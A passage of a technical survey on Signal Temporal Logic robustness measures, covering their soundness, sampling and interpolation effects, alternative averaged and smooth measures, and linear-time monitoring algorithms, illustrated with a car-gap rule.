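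STL predicates need the condition stated separately. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2016) repeats the inequality for predicates f(x) ≥ 0 without restricting f. If f = 2 · gap − 30 and the gap is 16 m, ρ is 2, but reducing the gap by 1 m reaches the boundary.

Even with suitable predicates, ρ can be smaller than the signed distance. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and a formula that requires x, at every instant, to lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together, the two ranges cover everything between −2 and 2, so the signal would have to move by 2 to violate the formula, and the signed distance is 2. The recursive rules compute a margin for each range separately and take the larger. The nearest edge of each range is 1 away from 0, so both margins are 1 and ρ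 is 1.

The rules go wrong because making an "or" false requires making both parts false at once. Moving the signal down to −1 takes it out of the first range but not the second, and moving it up to 1 takes it out of the second but not the first. The maximum is the larger of the smallest changes that make each part false, and a single change of that size may not make both false.

The difference between ρ and the signed distance can be infinite. In their other example, the signal stays at 0 and the formula requires x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0 at every instant. Every signal satisfies this formula, so the signed distance is +∞, but both predicate values are 0, so ρ is 0. The opposite can happen with "and". If a formula requires a gap of at least 20 m and at most 10 m, no signal can satisfy it, so the signed distance is −∞, but a gap of 15 m gives ρ = −5 m.

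Fainekos and Pappas trace the shortfall to four sources: an "or" between predicates, an "or" between larger subformulas, parts of a formula that are always true, and the supremum in "until", which is an "or" over instants. They also identify two fragments in which the measures agree, both of which allow negation only in front of predicates.

| Operators in the formula | When ρ equals the signed distance |
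|---|---|
| only "and" and "always" | when the signal satisfies the formula |
| only "or" and "eventually" | when the signal violates the formula |

A signal violates a formula made of "and" and "always" if it breaks just one condition at one instant. The distance to the nearest violation is therefore exactly the smallest of the individual distances, which the minimum computes.

The car-gap rule is in neither fragment, because it combines "always" with an implication and an "eventually", but the two measures still agree for it. Its margins, gap − 10 and gap − 15, both grow with the gap, so a larger gap never lowers ρ. If the drive satisfies the rule, lowering every reading by ρ brings ρ to zero, and lowering them slightly more makes it negative. There are therefore violating drives at distances just over ρ. If the drive violates the rule, the same argument works by raising the readings. It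 applies to any formula on one signal whose margins all increase with the signal or all decrease with it.

For other formulas, the true tolerance is at least what ρ guarantees but may be larger, so a small ρ doesn't prove that a violation is near.

ρ also depends on how someone writes the formula. In the example with two overlapping ranges, replacing them with the single range from −2 to 2 raises ρ from 1 to 2, although exactly the same signals satisfy both versions. Soundness rules out opposite signs for equivalent formulas, but not different sizes.

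Some rewritings of a formula never change its robustness, and Donzé and colleagues use soundness to prove this for the ones their software relies on. Suppose two formulas without negations are equivalent whatever predicates they contain, but have robustness 1 and 3 on some signal. Subtracting 2 from every predicate value would lower these to −1 and 1, making one formula false and the other true, which contradicts the equivalence. This argument doesn't apply to the rewriting of the two overlapping ranges, because that rewriting depends on the particular thresholds.

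### What happens between samples

All these guarantees apply to the signal that the monitor evaluates, which so far has been only the samples. Under the dense-time interpretation, the signal also covers the times between samples, which can change ρ and even the verdict.

Suppose we fill in the missing values as Donzé and colleagues do, with a straight line from each reading to the next. Between 1 and 2 s, the gap falls from 14 to 9 m, so at time t it is 19 − 5t. Two seconds later, at the recovery deadline, the gap is rising from 12 to 16 m and equals 8 + 4t. The two margins of the rule are therefore 9 − 5t and 4t − 7. They are equal at t = 16/9 s, where both are 1/9 m, the rule's lowest value in the drive. Interpolation therefore reduces ρ from 1 m to about 11 cm.

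In the samples alone, the gap first counts as too small at 2 s, so the deadline is 4 s, when the gap is 16 m. In the interpolated signal, the gap falls to 10 m at 1.8 s, so the deadline is 3.8 s, when the gap is only 15.2 m.

If the reading at 3 s is 10 m instead of 12 m, the sampled drive keeps the rule, with ρ still at 1 m, but the interpolated drive breaks it. The straight line from 10 to 16 m now reaches 15 m at about 3.83 s, which is too late, and ρ on the interpolated signal is −1/11 m.

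Straight lines between samples are also a guess, which Fainekos and Pappas replace with a bound. They assume a function E such that the signal's values at any two times t apart differ by at most E(t). If a quantity never changes faster than 3 units per second, for example, E(t) is 3t, with t in seconds. Under the conditions below, ρ for the continuous signal lies within E(Δτ) of ρ for the samples, where Δτ is the longest time between consecutive samples. The bound requires regular sampling, and the ends of every time interval in the formula must be multiples of the sampling step. The recording must also be long enough, unless all the intervals start at 0.

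The car-gap rule meets these conditions. The gap falls by 6 m in the first second, so the limit on its rate of change must be at least 6 m/s, and with one reading a second, E(Δτ) is at least 6 m. Even if E(Δτ) is exactly 6 m, the sampled value of 1 m guarantees only that the continuous ρ is between −5 and 7 m, so it could be positive or negative.

For this rule, a direct calculation narrows the range. Since a larger gap never lowers ρ, the worst drive is the one with the smallest gaps that fit the readings and the 6 m/s limit. In that drive, the gap falls from 14 m at 1 s to 10 m at about 1.67 s. Two seconds later it is only 14 m, a metre short of recovery. This drive's ρ is −0.5 m. The general bound of −5 m was very loose, but it was correct not to conclude from it that the rule held, because the seven readings are compatible with a violation.

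Faster sampling helps because E shrinks with the time between readings. A smaller margin requires faster sampling. If the true gap followed the straight lines, with ρ = 1/9 m, this method would need several dozen readings a second to certify the drive. A drive with a margin of several metres would need far fewer.

Fainekos and Pappas apply the method to the signal sin t + sin 2t, which never changes faster than 3 units per second. The formula requires that whenever the signal reaches 1.5, it falls to −1 or lower between π and 2π seconds later. With a sample every 0.2 s, the sampled ρ is about 0.74, which exceeds the E of 0.6, so the continuous signal satisfies the formula. For a simulated control system sampled every 0.01 s, they compute a sampled ρ of about 0.238 and an E of about 0.049, so the continuous ρ is between 0.189 and 0.287.

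They also have a version for irregular sampling, which yields only a verdict. It makes the formula stricter before checking the samples, by shortening the windows of "eventually" and lengthening those of "always" by Δτ at each end. With readings every half second, "recovers within two seconds" becomes "recovers between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds from now". If ρ for the stricter formula exceeds E(Δτ), the continuous signal satisfies the original formula. The shortened windows are usable if the sampling step is below a third of the shortest window, but the car's one-second step is half of its two-second window.

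*Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) criticizes this approach for needing robustness margins and strong assumptions about how smooth the signal is. It proposes a discrete-time logic and proves it equivalent to continuous-time STL under an assumption called the Signal Invariance Hypothesis. Smoothness assumptions can fail in driving. A car's own speed cannot jump, but the measured gap to the car ahead can fall from 40 to 15 m in an instant when another car cuts in. To allow for this, E must be at least 25 m, however fast the sensor samples.

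Sparse sampling can also leave a formula's time window without any samples. In an example from Fainekos and Pappas, a signal lasts 2.4 s and is sampled every half second up to 2 s, and the formula requires a condition to hold at every instant from 2.2 to 4.2 s. No sample falls in that window, so the formula counts as true with ρ = +∞, even if the signal broke the condition at 2.3 s.

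## What min and max hide, and the alternative measures

The perturbation theorem has a short proof because a minimum or maximum returns one of its inputs and discards the rest. For the same reason, recordings that an engineer would judge very differently can have the same ρ. Researchers have proposed many measures that use more of the recording. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven measures, including ρ, as goals for an automated car's planner. Most alternatives keep the guarantee about the sign but lose the guarantee about the size.

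### What a single value leaves out

The rule □[0,4](gap ≥ 10) requires a gap of at least 10 m for four seconds. Sampled once a second, one car's gaps are 14, 12, 9, 12 and 14 m, and another's are 9 m throughout. Both cars have ρ = −1 m, although the first car's gap is too short at one reading and the second's at all five.

The value also depends on only one part of the formula. If the rule also limits speed to 30 m/s, a gap that is 1 m too short gives ρ = −1 whether the car is driving at 20 m/s or speeding at 30.9 m/s. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) calls the dependence on one instant "locality" and the dependence on one part of the formula "masking". Many authors use "masking" for both.

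In a driving example from Halder and colleagues, two planned paths swing around a broken-down vehicle and cross the lane boundary by the same distance, but only one returns to the lane. Both paths have the same ρ for the rule "always stay in the lane", so maximising ρ does not favour the one that returns.

When the parts of a formula have different units, the arbitrary choice of units can determine which part masks the others. Suppose a car must keep a gap of at least 10 m and brake no harder than 3 m/s². With a gap of 12 m and braking of 2.5 m/s², the margins are 2 m and 0.5 m/s², so ρ is 0.5, the braking margin. If the engineer writes the braking in cm/s², its margin becomes 50, and ρ is 2, the gap margin. The verdict is the same and the perturbation theorem holds in both cases, but it allows errors of up to 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s² with the first choice of units, and up to 2 m and 2 cm/s² with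 the second.

Timing is also invisible. Donzé and Maler draw three signals that satisfy an "eventually" formula with the same ρ. One is positive for most of the window, one has a short spike, and one becomes positive just before the deadline. A slight delay would make the last one a violation. Here are four recordings that show this for ♦[0,4](gap ≥ 15):

| Recording | Gaps from t = 0 to 5 s (m) | ρ (m) |
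|---|---|---|
| early recovery | 12, 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 1 |
| short spike | 12, 12, 16, 12, 12, 12 | 1 |
| recovery at the deadline | 12, 12, 12, 12, 16, 16 | 1 |
| the same, a second later | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 16 | −3 |

This is consistent with the perturbation theorem, which applies only when each value changes by a limited amount. Delaying a steep rise by a second changes the reading at 4 s by 4 m, and the theorem covers only 1 m.

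### Slack measured in time

Donzé and Maler's time robustness replaces the predicate value with a duration. The left time robustness of a predicate at time t, written θ⁻, is how long the predicate has already had its current truth value. The right time robustness, θ⁺, is how long it will keep that value. Both are positive if the predicate is true and negative if it is false. The operators still use minima, maxima and sign changes.

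Suppose the gap changes linearly between the readings in the table. In the early recovery, it reaches 15 m at 0.75 s, which is 3.25 s before the window ends, so θ⁻ is 3.25 s. For the recovery at the deadline, θ⁻ is 0.25 s. In the last recording, the gap reaches 15 m at 4.75 s, and θ⁺ is −0.75 s because the recovery is 0.75 s late.

The sign still matches the verdict whenever the value is not zero. Donzé and Maler also prove a counterpart of the perturbation theorem. The verdict stays the same if predicates change truth value later by less than |θ⁻|, or earlier by less than |θ⁺|. For the short spike, θ⁻ is 0.5 s, because delaying only its start by that much would erase it. The whole recording could be 2.25 s late and still satisfy the formula.

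Time robustness does not keep the margin in metres, so a gap of 15.01 m and a gap of 25 m count equally, and θ⁻ and θ⁺ jump whenever a predicate changes truth value. It also still uses minima and maxima, so one value can mask the others. In one of Halder and colleagues' simulations, a car moved aside for an ambulance and had to return to its lane. With a version of time robustness that measures both backwards and forwards in time, the car drove off the road and did not come back.

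Donzé and Maler combine the two kinds of margin by computing time robustness for predicates tightened by an amount c. In the original car recording, the gap rises from 12 m at 3 s to 16 m at 4 s and 18 m at 5 s. At 5 s, θ⁻ for "gap ≥ 15" is 1.25 s with c = 0, 1 s with c = 1 m, 0.5 s with c = 2 m, and 0 with c = 3 m. This gives a trade-off curve instead of one number, which is informative for a person but awkward for an optimiser. Halder and colleagues know of no work that optimises it.

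### Averages

Replacing the minimum in "always" with an average lets every instant affect the score. Lindemann and Dimarogonas do this in their discrete average space robustness, which scores "always φ" as the mean value of φ over the window. For "φ until ψ", they average the mean of φ before the switch with the value of ψ at the switch, then choose the switching instant that gives the highest result. Because an average is linear, a controller can maximise this robustness by solving a convex quadratic program when the formula has no "or", and computers can solve such programs quickly.

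The average is not sound, because it can be positive for a drive that breaks the rule. For the car with one reading of 9 m, the margins are 4, 2, −1, 2 and 4 m, and their mean is 2.2 m. Lindemann and Dimarogonas therefore add separate constraints that force the controller to satisfy the formula.

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, restore soundness by switching between two formulas. Let η₁, …, η_N be the values of φ at the N instants in the window. The value of "always φ" is

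- (1/N) · Σ min(ηᵢ, 0), if any ηᵢ is zero or negative;
- ((1 + η₁) · … · (1 + η_N))^(1/N) − 1, if all are positive.

"And" works the same way as "always", and "or" and "eventually" mirror them. Mehdipour and colleagues choose the geometric mean for "always" because uneven values score lower than even ones with the same total. The effect is mild, because adding 1 to each value stops one margin near zero from pulling the whole product towards zero. For "eventually" they use the arithmetic mean when the formula holds, so one very good instant raises the score a lot.

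Finkeldei, Althoff and colleagues proposed a simpler mixture in 2025, which Halder and colleagues call duration-severity robustness. "Always" has the ordinary minimum if the formula holds and the first formula above if it fails. Here are the results for □[0,4](gap ≥ 10), in metres and without rescaling the signals:

| Gaps (m) | ρ | plain average | arithmetic-geometric | duration-severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
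| 14, 12, 9, 12, 14 | −1 | 2.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 14, 12, 11, 12, 14 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.39 | 1 |
| 11, 11, 11, 11, 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 2.39 in the third row is the fifth root of 5 · 3 · 2 · 3 · 5 = 450, minus 1. Both sound measures separate the brief violation from the lasting one. The arithmetic-geometric mean also separates the two drives that keep the rule, but its size is no longer the amount by which readings can change without breaking the rule. In the third drive, lowering the lowest reading by 1.1 m breaks the rule, although the score is 2.39 m. The score also jumps at the 10 m boundary. If the lowest reading in that drive were 10.01 m, the score would be 1.96 m, and at 9.99 m it would be −0.002 m.

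The perturbation theorem still holds for duration-severity robustness. This measure has the same sign as ρ and is never further from zero, because an average of violations cannot exceed the worst one. Any change smaller than its absolute value is therefore also smaller than |ρ|. However, the measure is very cautious for short violations. In continuous time, a gap that is 1 m too short for 0.1 s in a ten-second window scores −0.01 m.

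Power means give a family of such measures. For a violated "always", Halder and colleagues take the p-th power of each violation, average the powers, and take the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the worst violation, which is ρ. They credit Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta's 2025 work on generalized mean robustness with showing that many published measures are special cases.

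### Smooth approximations

An optimiser that follows gradients needs a function without kinks, and min and max have a kink wherever two inputs are equal. A common remedy is the log-sum-exp function, which Pant, Abbas and Mangharam used for ρ in 2017:

max_β(a₁, …, aₙ) = (1/β) · ln(e^(βa₁) + … + e^(βaₙ)), and min_β(a₁, …, aₙ) = −max_β(−a₁, …, −aₙ).

A larger β makes the approximation closer. *ScanSTL* (2026), a paper on evaluating robustness in parallel, states that the smooth maximum exceeds the true maximum by at most ln(n)/β. The smooth minimum falls below the true minimum by at most the same amount.

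The overestimate breaks soundness. If five readings are all 14.9 m, the formula "eventually gap ≥ 15" is false with ρ = −0.1 m, but the smooth value with β = 10 is about +0.06 m. The error is bounded, so requiring the smooth value to exceed a threshold restores soundness. The car-gap rule contains one maximum over three instants and one over two parts, which can add at most (ln 3 + ln 2)/β, or about 0.18 m with β = 10. If the smooth value is above 0.18 m, the rule holds, and the excess is a valid tolerance.

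*A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, by Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, removes the need for a threshold. It keeps the smooth minimum but replaces the maximum with a weighted average, in which aᵢ has weight e^(κaᵢ) and κ is a sharpness setting like β. An average never exceeds the largest input. If negations appear only in front of predicates, the smooth value is therefore never above ρ, so a positive value proves satisfaction with at least that tolerance, while a negative value leaves open whether the formula holds. The car that stays at 11 m keeps the rule by 1 m, but with a sharpness of 1 its smooth value is 1 − ln 5, about −0.61 m. A sharpness of 10 raises this to 0.84 m.

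Machine learning software now offers smooth approximations of min and max as standard. *STLCG++* (2025) describes the common practice of increasing the sharpness during training, so that the approximation is closest at the end, and warns that soundness may matter for some uses. *GradSTL* (2025) uses the proof assistant Isabelle to prove soundness, starting with the unsmoothed version, and to prove that the derivative is correct. *ScanSTL* keeps its smooth functions separate from its exact evaluator. Its fast method for "until" requires min and max to distribute over each other, which the exact functions do but their smooth versions do not.

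Smoothing barely helps with masking. With β = 25 and margins of 1 and 2 m, the larger margin contributes only about 10⁻¹¹ of the gradient. *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (Uzun, Elango and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect on five predicates with the same β. When an optimiser maximised their "and", it raised almost only the lowest predicate until another became the lowest. When it maximised their "or", it kept raising the highest one, even though another might have been easier to satisfy.

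### Rescaling and weights

Dividing each predicate value by the range of its quantity removes the units. If gaps reach 50 m and braking reaches 8 m/s², the earlier margins of 2 m and 0.5 m/s² become 0.04 and about 0.06, so the gap now determines ρ. Soundness still holds because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. The perturbation theorem also holds, with a separate tolerance for each quantity. At ρ = 0.04, the gap can be off by less than 2 m and the braking by less than 0.32 m/s² without changing the verdict.

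The choice of ranges still affects the result: with a gap range of 20 m, the gap margin becomes 0.1 and the braking determines ρ again. A range may also be hard to find. The arithmetic-geometric mean assumes signals between −1 and 1, but in *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021), Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues found this assumption awkward for a robot arm because its workspace limits are complicated. Halder and colleagues, whose driving rules involve distances, speeds and abstract measures of risk or comfort, set an upper limit for each rule by hand and leave automatic rescaling to future work.

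Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta introduced weighted STL in 2021 so that engineers could mark some parts of a formula as more important than others. The weights express priorities, not unit conversions. A weighting has to enlarge the negative margins of important parts and shrink their positive ones, so multiplying every margin by its weight does not work. With a weight of 3, a margin of −1 becomes −3 and dominates the minimum, as it should, but a margin of +1 becomes +3, and a less important part may then set the minimum. Any positive factor keeps the sign, and the tolerance for each part is |ρ| divided by the factor applied to it.

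Halder and colleagues object that good weights vary with the driving situation, are easy to misread and often require rescaling the signals first. They instead put the rules in a strict order of priority, so that no improvement in lane keeping can make up for a collision.

### Properties that cannot hold together

The variety of measures partly reflects a mathematical limit. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, list the properties that a rule for "and" should have if a learning algorithm uses the result as its reward:

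- Soundness: the sign shows whether all parts hold.
- Idempotence: combining equal margins gives that same margin, and the order of the parts doesn't matter.
- Smoothness: the function has no kinks.
- Shadow-lifting: raising one of several equal margins raises the result.
- Boundedness: the result lies between the smallest and the largest margin.
- Scale invariance: doubling every margin doubles the result.

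The ordinary minimum lacks smoothness and shadow-lifting. The arithmetic-geometric mean lacks smoothness and scale invariance.

No rule for combining margins can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. If one margin is 0 and the other is positive, the result must be 0, because it is continuous and has to change sign when the first margin does. So when both margins are 0, raising either one alone leaves the result at 0, and both slopes there are 0. If the rule is smooth, raising both margins by a tiny ε then leaves the result unchanged to first order, but idempotence requires it to rise by ε.

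Varnai and Dimarogonas therefore require smoothness only where the smallest margin is unique. All six properties can then hold, but the rule cannot be monotone, so improving one margin sometimes lowers the result. With the setting used in their experiments, their own measure rises from −1 to about −0.92 when one margin stays at −1 and the other rises from −1 to −0.6. If the second margin then rises to 0, the result falls to −0.97, and at +1 it is almost −1 again.

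Uzun and colleagues propose a smooth measure whose sign always matches that of the minimum, so by the proof above it cannot be idempotent. For two positive margins a and b with equal weights, it is (ε² + a²b²)^(1/4) − √ε, where ε is a small positive constant. With ε = 0.01, two margins of 1 m give 0.90 m, and two margins of 10 cm give only about 2 cm. Margins of 10 cm and 10 m also give 0.90 m, so the perturbation theorem does not hold. This matters less for their purpose, which is to let standard optimisers find paths for a quadrotor and a landing rocket.

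### The case for plain min and max

A safety margin should describe the worst moment, as the minimum does. Suppose a car has 30 m to spare at 99 readings and 1 cm at the remaining one. Its ρ is 1 cm, while its arithmetic-geometric mean is about 29 m. An engineer deciding whether sensor error could have hidden a violation needs the 1 cm figure. The engineer can also trace the minimum to the instant and predicate that produced it, and look up what happened there.

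Halder and colleagues make a similar argument about violations. If one requirement fails by 100 and another holds by 0.1, the power mean with p = 1 gives −50, which understates the failure and makes its cause harder to identify. Their measure therefore keeps plain min and max for all the operators and changes only how predicates are scored. At each instant, it combines the predicate's margin with how long the predicate keeps its sign. The sign of the result is still sound, but its size is no longer a tolerance. With the weight they use, a margin of 1 cm held for the whole planning period scores about 15.

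They tested the measures on 21 hand-drawn paths around the broken-down vehicle. Partway through the manoeuvre, ρ gave the same value to all eleven paths that would turn back towards the lane, and a smooth version gave nearly the same value to nine of them. The power mean, duration-severity robustness and their own measure separated the paths. Computing their measure for the lane rule took 1.64 microseconds per path, compared with 0.87 for ρ, but total planning time rose only from 355 to 377 milliseconds. Speed is therefore a weak reason to prefer ρ in planning.

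Experiments with robots give mixed results. Varnai and Dimarogonas trained a simulated robot to keep visiting two regions, running each setting 25 times. Their measure led to success 20–25% sooner than ρ did. But when the robot had no extra guidance, ρ led to a workable solution in 84% of runs, their measure in 60% and the arithmetic-geometric mean in 48%. With weak guidance, ρ and their measure both reached 100%, and the arithmetic-geometric mean fell to 28%.

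Dhonthi and colleagues had a simulated robot arm reach three regions within set times. In the more successful of their two series of attempts, the arm met all the requirements 30% of the time with Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin's smooth measure, 27% with Varnai and Dimarogonas's and 13% with ρ. In the other series, no measure did better than 7%. Each attempt took about 25 minutes. The series were short, so small differences between these rates mean little.

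Training a learning algorithm to maximize average ρ can also favor a strategy that often breaks the rule. A strategy with ρ = 10 in 30% of runs and −1 in the rest averages 2.3, which beats a strategy that always has ρ = 1, although it breaks the rule in 70% of runs. ρ also depends on the whole history of a run, whereas standard reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error, is designed for rewards that depend only on the current state. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) avoid average ρ as a training goal because it can reward such rule-breaking strategies. They instead derive rewards from an automaton that tracks progress through the formula, and aim for the highest probability of satisfying it. In their simulations, this gave higher satisfaction rates and higher ρ than training on robustness-based rewards.

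## Computing the degree on a complete recording

A test drive can produce hundreds of thousands of samples, and a program that applied the rules for ρ literally would repeat a lot of work. For "eventually" with a window of w samples, it would make w − 1 comparisons at every instant. At 100 samples a second, 17 minutes of driving produce about 100,000 samples, and a ten-second window takes about 100 million comparisons. The method that Donzé and colleagues adopted in 2013 finds the same maxima with at most 200,000 comparisons. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the length of the recording, and longer windows do not slow it down. They built it into Breach, a toolbox for analysing complex systems by simulation.

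### One signal for each subformula

The algorithm follows the formula's parse tree, which has the outermost operator at the top, its subformulas below it, and the predicates at the bottom. In the car-gap rule □[0,4]( (gap below 10) → ♦[0,2](gap ≥ 15) ), "always" is at the top. Below it is the implication, which has two branches, "gap below 10" and "eventually", and "gap ≥ 15" is below "eventually".

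The program starts with the predicates and works up the formula. At each node it computes ρ for that subformula at every instant, not only at t = 0, and stores the result as a new signal, called the robustness signal. For ♦[0,2](gap ≥ 15), its samples are the row 5, −1, 1, 3, 3 from the hand calculation. The next operator up uses all of these values, and storing them lets the program compute each one only once, even when windows overlap.

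In dense time, each signal is a finite list of points joined by straight lines. For every point, the program stores the time, the value and the slope of the line that follows. Every STL operator turns signals of this form into another signal of the same form, so the output of one node can be the input of the next. To negate a signal, the program flips the signs of its values and slopes.

### Where two signals cross

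For "and", "or" and "implies", the program merges the time stamps of the two input signals and adds every point where their lines cross, because comparing the signals only at their stored points would miss crossings in between. For "and", it keeps the lower signal at each of these points. If the two are equal, it keeps the one with the smaller slope, which is the lower one immediately afterwards.

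In the interpolated car recording, such a crossing at t = 16/9 s lowers ρ to 1/9 m. A program that compared the margins only at their stored points would miss the crossing and report 1 m.

Crossings add points to the combined signal. Two signals with n and m points have at most n + m different time stamps and at most n + m crossings, so the combined signal can have up to four times as many points as the longer input.

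### The largest value in a sliding window

"Eventually" needs the largest value in a window that slides along the signal. Lemire, in *Streaming Maximum-Minimum Filter Using No More than Three Comparisons per Element*, solves this by keeping a queue of candidates, the readings that could still be the largest in the current window or a later one. For each new reading, the program does the following:

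1. It removes the reading at the front of the queue if that reading is now too old for the window.
2. It removes readings from the back of the queue for as long as they are no larger than the new one.
3. It adds the new reading at the back.

The largest reading in the window is then at the front. Step 2 is safe because the new reading is at least as large as the ones it removes and stays in the window longer, so they can never be needed.

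For ♦[0,2] on the car's samples, the window covers three readings:

| New reading | Removed | Queue afterwards | Window | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m at 0 s | – | 20 | not yet full | – |
| 14 m at 1 s | – | 20, 14 | not yet full | – |
| 9 m at 2 s | – | 20, 14, 9 | 0–2 s | 20 |
| 12 m at 3 s | 20 (too old), 9 (beaten) | 14, 12 | 1–3 s | 14 |
| 16 m at 4 s | 14 (too old), 12 (beaten) | 16 | 2–4 s | 16 |
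| 18 m at 5 s | 16 (beaten) | 18 | 3–5 s | 18 |
| 17 m at 6 s | – | 18, 17 | 4–6 s | 18 |

The right-hand column contains 20, 14, 16, 18 and 18. Subtracting the 15 m threshold gives 5, −1, 1, 3 and 3, the same values as the hand calculation.

For a recording of n samples, the queue needs at most 2n comparisons, whatever the width of the window, because each reading enters the queue once and leaves it at most once. Each comparison either removes a reading or ends the search for the new reading, and each of these can happen at most n times. A single large reading can clear a long queue, but the program never has to compare the removed readings again. In the table, the queue needs seven comparisons, while checking the five windows separately takes ten. With a window of a thousand samples, checking separately takes about five hundred times as many comparisons as the queue.

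"Always" works the same way with the smallest value. Lemire's program finds both the largest and the smallest value with at most three comparisons per reading, while the direct method takes 2w − 2. The program took about 0.15 s to process a million points of random noise at every window width, on a desktop processor from the early 2000s.

The same queue also works for monitors that process samples as they arrive. *MSTLO* (Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) timed such monitors and found that the time per sample of its own "always" monitor stayed constant as the window grew to 5,000 samples. The time per sample of RTAMT's discrete-time monitor grew in proportion to the window because it has no such queue. *Reelay* (2026) also reports that RTAMT slows down substantially or fails to finish as time bounds grow.

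In dense time, the ends of the window usually fall between samples. A signal made of straight lines then reaches its largest value either at a sample inside the window or at one of the window's ends. Donzé and colleagues therefore take the maximum of three signals: the front of the queue, the original signal shifted by a, and the original shifted by b. For the car, the largest gap in the next two seconds is at first the gap at the left end of the window, which falls to 12.9 m at t = 11/9 s. From then until 3 s, it is the gap at the right end, which rises to 18 m. It then stays at 18 m because the 18 m sample is inside the window.

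### Until

"Until" is harder because the value of each possible switching instant depends on the smallest value of φ up to that instant. Donzé and colleagues avoid a separate search for every starting time by rewriting the formula:

φ U[a,b] ψ is equivalent to ♦[a,b] ψ ∧ □[0,a](φ U ψ).

The U without an interval has no deadline. The "eventually" part requires ψ to hold at some instant between a and b. The "always" part requires φ to hold from now until a, and from then on until some later instant at which ψ holds. If that later instant comes after b, φ has held throughout the window, so it has held up to the instant inside the window at which ψ holds, as the original formula requires. D'Souza and Tabareau devised the rewriting for yes/no verdicts in 2004, and Donzé and colleagues proved that it also preserves ρ.

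The rewriting relies on the paper's definition of "until", which requires φ to still hold at the switching instant. If φ did not have to hold at that instant, φ U ψ would be true wherever ψ is true. The right-hand side could then be true when ψ always holds and φ never does, even though φ U[a,b] ψ would be false for any a above 0.

After the rewriting, only the "until" without a deadline needs a new method, and a single pass from the end of the recording to the beginning is enough. On samples, the rule is

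h(t) = min( p(t), max( q(t), h(t + 1) ) ),

where p and q are the robustness signals of φ and ψ, and h is −∞ after the last sample. In words, φ must hold now, and either ψ holds now or "φ until ψ" holds at the next sample. Here is the pass for (gap ≥ 10) U (gap ≥ 15), filled in from right to left:

| t (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = gap − 10 | 10 | 4 | −1 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
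| q = gap − 15 | 5 | −1 | −6 | −3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| h | 5 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

We can now evaluate (gap ≥ 10) U[1,4] (gap ≥ 15) at t = 0 with two lookups. The largest gap from 1 to 4 s is 16 m, so the "eventually" part has robustness 16 − 15 = 1 m. The smallest h from 0 to 1 s is −1 m, and ρ is the smaller of these two values, −1 m. The gap reaches 15 m in time, but it falls to 9 m first.

In dense time, the program makes the same backward pass over the straight segments between points. If φ's value falls along a segment, its smallest value so far on that segment is its current value, and if it rises, the smallest is its value at the start of the segment. Both cases reduce to pointwise minima and running maxima, which the program can already compute.

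The pseudocode in the 2013 paper swaps the opening steps of these two cases, although the derivation just before it is correct. For example, if φ's value falls from 5 to 0 on a segment while ψ's rises from 0 to 5, the best time to switch is halfway, where both are 2.5, but the printed steps give 5 at the start of the segment.

### How the cost depends on the formula

Computing each operator takes time proportional to the length of its inputs, but the output can be longer than the inputs because crossings and window ends add points. In the car recording, there are five readings between 0 and 4 s, but the interpolated signal for the implication has eight points there. An operator higher up in the formula takes this longer list as input and can lengthen it again.

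Donzé and colleagues show that the total time is at most proportional to

|φ| · d^h · |w|,

where |φ| is the number of nodes in the parse tree, |w| is the number of samples, d is a constant and h is the height of the formula. The height is the largest number of "and" and "until" operators on any path from the top of the tree to a predicate, after the program has rewritten the other operators in terms of these. The car-gap rule has height 3, because "always", the implication and "eventually" each count once. For a fixed formula, d^h is a fixed number, so the time grows linearly with the recording. If a monitor evaluates only the samples, as under the discrete-time interpretation, every signal has at most one value per sample and the factor d^h disappears.

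The growth in dense time is real for some formulas. Donzé and colleagues construct a signal x that is 0 until 5 s, falls to −1 at 6 s, stays there until 7 s and is back at 0 by 8 s. Four points describe it. Their formula φ₁ is

□[0,½]( ♦[0,2](x ≥ 0) ∧ ♦[2,4](x ≥ 0) ).

♦[0,2] turns the dip into a V that is a third as wide and half as deep, and ♦[2,4] produces the same V two seconds earlier. The "and" keeps both, and □[0,½] widens each into a half-size copy of the original dip. Putting φ₁ in place of x ≥ 0 and halving all the time bounds gives φ₂, which turns two dips into four. Each level adds 3 to the formula's height and doubles the number of points. After ten levels, the height is 30 and the number of points has grown from 4 to 4,096. The same growth affects yes/no monitoring, because every dip is an interval in which the subformula is false.

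They also measured how much the output typically grows, using 100 random formulas at each height from 1 to 20 on signals of 1,000 random samples. At height 20, some formulas produced a hundredth as many points as the input, and others more than 10,000 times as many. The largest ratios of output to input points grew roughly as 1.7^h with height h, and the average as 1.12^h. These rates give ratios of about 40,000 and 10 at height 20, and about 5 and 1.4 at height 3, the height of the car-gap rule.

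Donzé and colleagues acknowledge that random noise and deliberately tall formulas are a harsh test. In other experiments, formulas that were tall only because they combined many conditions with "and" did not show exponential growth, so nested temporal operators seem to be the main cause of that growth. People rarely write deeply nested requirements, because they are hard to understand. Donzé and colleagues leave open whether the worst case occurs with requirements used in practice.

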